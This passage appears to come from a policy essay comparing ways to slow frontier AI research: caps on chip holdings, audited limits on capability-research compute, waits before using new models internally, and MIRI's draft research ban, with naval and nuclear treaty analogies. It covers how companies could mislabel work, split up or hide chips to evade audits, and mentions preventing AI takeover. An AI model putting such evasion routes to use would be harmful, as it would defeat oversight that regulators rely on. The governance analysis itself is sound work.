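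Under a construction moratorium, the number of chips each developer uses for research could still change. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 moved about 300,000 H100-equivalents between developers without any new construction, and a developer with fewer customers could move chips from inference to research. A moratorium would still slow the leaders' research compared with continued fourfold growth. For someone who mainly wants AI to advance more slowly, that may matter more than equality between developers. A government could also use a moratorium to limit the total number of chips and a holdings cap to limit how many of them one developer may hold.

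### Warships and nuclear tests

Governments have faced the choice before between limiting the size of each item and limiting the total. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example of setting a limit below the existing maximum, since it made the naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty also set different rules for different kinds of ship.

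The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both the size of each capital ship, normally to 35,000 tons, and each navy's total. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. The treaty limited cruisers, which were smaller and faster, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but set no total for them. The navies then competed in cruisers and built many of them right up to the limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added totals for cruisers, allowing the United States 18 with 8-inch guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12.

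The cruiser rules closely resemble a per-run cap, and their history supports the prediction that competitors will stop competing on size and start competing on numbers. It also suggests that a cap on totals is harder to agree on. An attempt to limit cruisers at Geneva failed in 1927, and France and Italy did not accept the London limits on them. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and both sets of limits ended after 1936. The London quotas were unequal because each country bargained from the fleet it had. Large AI developers would presumably ask for larger quotas because they already hold more chips.

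Chips are harder to assign to one owner's total than cruisers were, because chips can be rented out. Adding more of them also brings smaller gains, since the thousandth experiment is usually worth much less than the tenth, while a second cruiser was worth nearly as much as the first. For this reason, the lack of a limit on totals was probably a bigger problem for navies than it would be for AI research.

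The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is an even closer match. It limited each underground test of an American or Soviet nuclear weapon to 150 kilotons. The two countries also promised to keep the number of tests "to a minimum", but the treaty set no figure. They carried out several hundred more before stopping in the early 1990s. Scher and colleagues credit the treaty with hindering the development of larger warheads to some extent, which was its purpose, but work on new designs below the limit continued.

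A companion treaty of 1976 covered nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals. It kept the limit of 150 kilotons for each explosion but also limited a group of explosions to 1,500 kilotons in total. The group limit resembles a rule that adds together the training runs in one project. The treaty did not limit the number of groups.

A cap on total chips could also be a mistake, because developers would try to get more research out of each chip. Scher and colleagues note a similar problem with the SALT I agreement of 1972, which froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles. It did not limit the warheads on each missile, and both countries responded by fitting several. Barnett expects scarce computing to push researchers towards methods that take less computing to develop and that help most in small training runs. Those methods would do the most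 to weaken a per-run cap.

### Splitting, lost scale and outside rivals

The easiest way to evade a holdings cap is to split into several companies. OpenAI could have divided its fleet at the end of 2025 among four firms, each with fewer than 500,000 chips. If they shared their results, they could do nearly the same research as before. MIRI's draft already forbids governments from breaking up or reassigning clusters to escape its rules, and a common-control test would catch four subsidiaries with one parent. But that test would not catch independent companies that agreed to exchange results.

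The regulator could count such companies as one developer if they shared unpublished research. This would not restrict open publication, which is good because the spread of ideas is one of the main ways smaller developers keep up. Some secret exchanges would escape notice, but the cap would still have some effect, because running research across four companies with separate owners and competing interests is much harder than running it inside one.

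Another objection is that a cap on holdings would lose the efficiency of large fleets. The loss would be greater in research than in training or serving, because developers who cannot pool their chips will often repeat one another's failed experiments. The objection is not very convincing for training under a per-run cap of 10^24 FLOP, since 370 chips can finish the largest permitted run in three months. Serving a capped model does not require a huge fleet either, because one with 90 billion parameters fits on a few H100s at 8-bit precision, and a company can add copies as it gains users.

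The transition would also be expensive. Renting 3.6 million H100-equivalents costs about $48 billion to $95 billion a year at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on contracts lasting several years, so a sudden limit would leave developers paying for chips they could not use, or cloud companies without customers for them. A government could reduce the damage by letting old contracts run out. But fleets have grown so fast that most of the chips are new, so a cap introduced this way might not constrain developers for years.

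The hardest objection to answer is that countries that do not take part could gain an advantage. If the United States limited each of its developers to 500,000 H100-equivalents and China put its roughly one million into a single project, that project would have about twice the computing power of any American developer. Without the cap, OpenAI alone would have more computing power than the Chinese project. American companies would still have far more chips in total, but the cap would forbid them to combine those chips.

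China probably could not spare all its chips for this. A limit of a million would avoid the reversal even if China could, but it would not have affected Meta or SpaceXAI. A joint agreement would be better still, and MIRI's draft assumes one. The London treaty also let a member exceed its quota if new construction by an outside country threatened the member's security. A holdings cap could include a similar clause, based on the size of the largest known foreign chip fleet. But a rival's data centres may be hard to measure from outside, and companies that wanted more chips would have a strong incentive to overestimate them.

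## Capping the computing used for experiments

A holdings cap applies to every chip regardless of its use, so a limit low enough to restrict experiments would also leave a popular service short of chips. An experiment-compute cap limits only the computing a developer uses for capability research. The developer could hold any number of chips and use the computing outside the cap to serve customers or study safety. But a regulator would have to find out what the chips are being used for, which takes far more access than counting them.

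### From minimum shares to a research cap

The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and suggests policies for it. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues listed four tentative options for slowing American companies. The simplest was a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing to serve customers. Another would require companies to use at least a set share of their computing to serve customers and another share for safety research that they publish, for example 70% and 25%. A third would limit which models companies could use for AI research, and the fourth would limit how much risk they could impose, for example to a 1% existential risk per month.

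The minimum shares indirectly cap capability research at 5% of a developer's computing. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that would have been about 87,000 H100-equivalents, still almost nine times the total held by the laboratory with 10,000 chips. Lifland and colleagues wanted the government to measure how fast models were improving and adjust the minimums accordingly.

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed limiting capability research directly. Companies would first publish audited accounts of how they use their computing, then move some of it out of capability research. The table shows an imaginary company before and after the change.

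| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service whose output later feeds into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not improve capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row counts as capability computing, which brings the totals to 66% and about 20%.

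A starting share of about two-thirds is plausible for a leading developer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. Some of that presumably paid for safety work and idle chips. Epoch AI estimated that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research.

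If 7% of a developer's fleet is idle, the developer also cannot meet the August minimums of 70% for customer service and 25% for safety, because they add up to 95% of the fleet and only 93% is in use. The regulator would have to measure the shares against the chips in use.

### How an audited disclosure works

Dean and Larsen's procedure has four steps: logging, classification, disclosure and audit. The company first records every job run on its chips in a database, along with the chip-hours used. For a research job, the record includes the person responsible, the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For a job that serves a customer, the record includes the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It also includes the conversation, unless the company has agreed not to keep that customer's data.

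The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much of its capacity was idle. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability work and everything else.

In the third step, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It also explains its method, estimates its error rate and describes perhaps 30 of the projects it labelled as non-capability work. It picks these at random, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a fraction f of the computing under that label really went to capability research, then

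chance that the sample includes a mislabelled project = 1 − (1 − f)^30

The chance that mislabelled computing turns up in a single report is 96% if a tenth of the computing is mislabelled, but only 45% if a fiftieth is. Over a year of reports, even the smaller amount would almost certainly turn up. Readers would still have to recognise a capability project from the company's own description of it.

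Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements have consequences, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial filings as soon as possible. This would give executives a reason to check the figures themselves, although it would not rule out deception or a conspiracy hidden from the leadership.

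Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to mislabel their work. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. If this means 6% of total computing, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might be using 21%, two-fifths more than it was allowed.

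Other rules would need similar audits. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company can evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computing. Auditors must therefore check that visible chips are doing what the company says and that the company has no hidden chips. A ban on using a new model for research, for example, requires auditors to know which models are running on every internal chip.

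### Work that is hard to classify

Gan cites research showing that cloud companies can tell whether a job is training or inference. It is harder to tell whether a job is for safety or capability, and many jobs serve both. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety. This closes an obvious loophole, but such safety projects would then compete with ordinary capability research for the same small allowance. A company might drop them first if they contributed less to its next product. Dean and Larsen concede that a precise definition is hard to write, but they think the exact line matters little, provided that work outside the cap cannot have large effects on capability.

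The August proposal would have auditors check that a company had published all the code and results from the 25% share, with limited exceptions, rather than judge whether each project was really about safety. A company would gain little from hiding capability research there, because its rivals could read it. Publication would also help smaller developers, since a quarter of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 436,000 H100-equivalents, far more than they could use for safety research themselves. Chinese developers would also get any capability advances the work produced.

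In Gan's model, a regulator that fixes a constant safety share before it knows how well safety research works usually loses little. The loss can be larger if safety work also advances capability, which makes it harder to choose a good rule in advance.

A company may answer a customer's question in January and decide in March to train on the answer. Its January disclosure would then be wrong, and the company would have to correct it. Dean and Larsen count only the answers that are used in training, including those the company paraphrases first. This seems fair in one way, because the company would have answered the customers anyway. But a company that picks the best thousand answers out of a million benefits from all million, and the rule counts only the thousand. The cap would also enlarge this source of data, since customer service's share more than doubles in the example.

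Coding agents are the third hard case. In one afternoon, the same agent may write training code, which is capability research, and fix the company's billing system, which is not. The logs therefore link agents and the jobs they start in both directions, so an auditor can trace a training experiment back to the agent that started it. For customers whose conversations the company does not keep, the auditor sees only the number of tokens and cannot check what the work was for.

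If research by AI agents counts towards the cap, the agents would use computing that could otherwise go to experiments. At the usage OpenAI reported in October 2026, agents for 1,000 researchers would take 2% to 4% of the computing fleet it had at the end of 2025. If capability computing were capped at 15% of that fleet, the agents would use between an eighth and a quarter of the capped amount.

Companies can game any system of labels, and critics doubt that auditors would keep up. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) finds limits on research inputs attractive because they are easy to measure and agree on, but adds that they "seem fairly easy to game". Leicht also notes that such limits have unusual political support. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing from research to inference, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has similarly argued for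 spending more on products.

### How much a 15% cap would slow research

Lifland argues that slowing research works much better than only delaying training runs. If researchers keep finding better methods while training runs are delayed, unused methods build up, and capabilities may jump when the runs resume. A per-run cap has the same weakness if governments later raise it, and the developer that had done the most experiments would then gain the most.

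In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that delaying one pre-training run by six weeks would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if research continued, but suspects the true delay would be slightly longer.

In the blog version of their proposal, also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, by about a year. The AI Futures Project makes forecasts like this with a computer model of AI progress, comparing the dates at which AI reaches a given level with and without a policy. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail of their proposal.

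A simpler calculation with Gan's model gives a similar result. Gan based the model's main scenario on an example from the AI Futures Project, so it is not an independent check. For a given quality of AI model,

speed of research ∝ (research share × total computing)^0.5

Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% is a 4.3-fold cut. It lowers the speed of research to 48% of what it was, because √(15 ÷ 64) ≈ 0.48. Gan assumes that total computing doubles every six months, so research speed doubles every 12 months even without better models. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. With the cap it takes T months, where

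0.48 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

Each side of the equation is the computing effort needed to reach the same level of AI. The solution is about 27 months under the cap, compared with 18 months at full speed, which is a delay of nine months. If the full-speed period were three years, the delay would be about 11 months, and for still longer periods it approaches 12.6 months, so a one-year delay is at the upper end of what this model predicts. If audit errors meant that the true research share under the cap was 21%, the delay in the 18-month case would fall from nine months to about seven.

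The delay is limited because the fleet keeps growing. With fourfold growth a year, total computing makes up for a 4.3-fold cut in just over a year:

4^t = 64 ÷ 15, so t ≈ 1.05 years

At threefold growth, the developer takes 16 months to regain the amount of computing it had for capability research before the cap, and the amount continues to grow after that. The developer stays about a year behind where it would have been without the cap, but it does not fall further behind.

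To slow research for longer, a regulator would have to slow the growth of research computing, as in the slowdown Whitfill and colleagues modelled. A share cap does this only if the permitted share keeps falling. The table shows the shares that would hold a developer's research computing constant while its fleet grew fourfold a year.

| Start of year | Permitted share |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% |
| 2028 | 3.8% |
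| 2029 | 0.9% |

If the audit error is 6% of total computing, the permitted share would be smaller than that error by 2028. The alternative is to stop the fleet from growing, for example with a moratorium on new data centres. The cut would then be permanent, and under Gan's square-root rule research would take about twice as long to reach each milestone.

Larsen and Dean accept that a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable, such as MIRI's international agreement.

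The cost to companies depends partly on whether customers can use the chips no longer used for research. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has usually exceeded capacity, which suggests that Anthropic could sell the extra capacity. But Anthropic also warns in the filing that if its needs change, it may be left with infrastructure poorly suited to them.

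Gan also tests the opposite policy, which leaves capability research alone and takes computing for safety from customers. If most of the safety work comes early, this policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51% without delaying new capabilities. The best of the tested rules that also slowed research did less than one percentage point better. However, once research's share of computing exceeds about 64%, customers lose less service if the safety computing comes from research. The laboratory whose accounts put 73% of computing outside customer service should therefore take the extra computing from research. These results depend on assumed risks and a single hypothetical laboratory, so they are more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for estimating the actual danger.

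### A share or an absolute amount

A share cap slows large and small developers in the same proportion. The table compares it with two absolute caps, which limit the number of H100-equivalents a developer may use for capability research. The comparison assumes that both developers would otherwise use half their chips for research, and it counts all of that computing as full-size runs of 10^24 FLOP.

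| Rule | OpenAI's runs per year | Runs per year, 10,000 chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on research | 9,500 | 55 | 174 |
| 15% of each fleet | 2,900 | 16 | 174 |
| At most 50,000 H100-equivalents | 550 | 55 | 10 |
| At most 5,000 H100-equivalents | 55 | 55 | 1 |

Capping the share of chips each developer can use for research could widen the gap in research computing. If the smaller laboratory has few customers and now puts 90% of its chips into research, OpenAI has 97 times its research computing. With both capped at 15%, the ratio would rise to 174, and the smaller laboratory would have to find customers for most of its chips, rent them out or leave them idle. Applying the cap only to the largest developers would instead cut the ratio to about 29.

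A share cap also lets a developer do more research as it grows. To use one more chip for research, a developer at the limit needs almost seven more chips in total. The other six can earn money from customers, so a developer with a popular product can expand its research while one without customers cannot afford to. The regulator should at least leave idle chips out of the total, so that a developer can't raise its allowance by buying chips it doesn't intend to use.

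An absolute cap removes these incentives and would close much of the gap between holders, but someone has to choose the number. A cap of 50,000 chips would not affect the smaller laboratory but would cut OpenAI's research computing 17-fold, so OpenAI would presumably fight it much harder than a rule that set the same percentage for every company. The regulator would also have to keep revising the conversion between different chips and watch for companies that split their research among several firms.

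An absolute cap low enough to equalise developers also needs much more accurate audits than a share cap does. An audit error of 6% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would be about 105,000 H100-equivalents, twice the larger of the two absolute caps. Even if auditors reduced the error to 1%, OpenAI could hide 17,000 H100-equivalents, more than the smaller laboratory's entire fleet.

Both designs affect competition with China. Parrack puts the American advantage in total computing at about nine to one. If American companies limited capability research to 15% of their computing and Chinese companies kept spending 64%, the American advantage in research computing would fall to about 2.1 to one, close to the twofold margin at which Parrack thinks the United States could still extend its lead. But a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the computing of its Chinese counterpart,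 so it would have about 18% less for research. American companies would have to pool their research to use the country's remaining advantage. With a low absolute cap, each American laboratory would fall further behind unless China adopted the same rule.

### Waiting before using a new model

Another approach lets companies do as many experiments as they like but limits which AI systems can help with them. Under a deployment lag, a company may use only models above a certain age for AI research. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a lag of about nine months. Under a freeze, a company may not use any model above a fixed level of capability for this research.

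Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) compared both rules with a research cap in the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They found caps "similarly good or slightly better" but were open to changing their minds. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag or freeze does more in the long run. They would prefer to combine the two if politics allowed it, and would otherwise support whichever rule is clearly more feasible.

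The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues instead that blocking the internal use of new models is a better way to slow AI than moving computing away from research. He mostly discusses this as part of a system in which a company must show that a model is safe before using it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that such a system lets research continue, and that others could steal the results even if the company never builds a dangerous model. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so assessors would rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let companies continue.

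In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposes a much shorter lag as part of federal legislation. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait on its own. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

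*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland had published estimates for two earlier milestones the day before. Both sets of estimates are shown here as delays in reaching each milestone.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
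|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The delay to the later milestones is longer than the wait, presumably because each new generation of models has to wait again. But it is still short, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

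Lifland thinks even the 14-day version has some value as practice. Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon.

A waiting period could narrow the gap between the leader and its followers a little, depending on whom it covers. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a follower seven months behind would not have to wait. A 60- to 90-day rule of this kind would reduce the leader's advantage in research agents from about seven months to four or five. If the waiting period applied to every developer's new models, the gap would stay roughly the same.

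Neither version limits how many copies of an older model a developer can run or how many experiments it can do. A freeze on its own would make these missing limits more important, because it would shift competition from model quality to chip holdings. Once every developer's agents had reached the permitted level, no developer could get ahead in research by using better models, but the one with the most chips could still run the most agents.

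The rule must also cover the leader's customers. If a company releases a model that it may not yet use for its own research, a rival could buy access and use it for research immediately. Delaying the public release avoids this, but *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that such delays widen the gap between a company's internal models and those everyone else can use. It tentatively recommends delays only if the company's research slows down too.

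### Banning the research itself

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, is the strictest proposal. It would cap training runs and also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. The second ban would presumably cover research on new ways to train large models on small, scattered groups of chips. Without these bans, the cap on training would have to fall repeatedly as methods improved.

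A cap on the computing used for experiments would be a weak substitute. Barnett found that many important innovations took very little computing to develop. Even a developer limited to 5,000 H100-equivalents for research could repeat the published experiments behind all 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue about 36 times a year.

But research that needs few chips is also hard to detect. The experiments behind two-thirds of Barnett's innovations were small enough to need no approval under the draft, so inspectors would have to learn of such work mainly from interviews and whistleblowers.

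The list of approved methods removes most of the reward for breaking the research ban, even if inspectors miss the original experiments. A developer that secretly found a better training method could still use it in small runs, but inspectors reviewing its code could refuse to allow it in any run above 10^22 FLOP.

Capping the computing used for experiments would also narrow the gap between large and small holders more than any share cap would. If the approved methods are open to everyone, a laboratory with 10,000 chips can train as good a model as OpenAI can, apart from differences in data and skill. OpenAI could still serve more customers, run its models for longer and try more small experiments below the monitored level. If the coalition kept some approved methods secret to protect the companies that invented them, part of the gap would remain.

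Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up some beneficial AI capabilities, expose sensitive information to inspectors, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian governments. It would also end the American lead in AI, which makes political support in Washington hard to win. Leicht doubts pauses in general and argues that it would be a blunder to stop AI progress and restart it later in a worse position.

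A list of approved methods could also block good ideas. A new method may make training cheaper for medical research but also bring a capped run closer to a dangerous capability, and inspectors would have to decide whether to allow it. Dean and Larsen's auditors face a similar judgement when they classify safety work, but if they make a mistake, a company loses part of its research allowance. Under MIRI's rules, a mistaken refusal could keep a useful method out of every large training run in the world.
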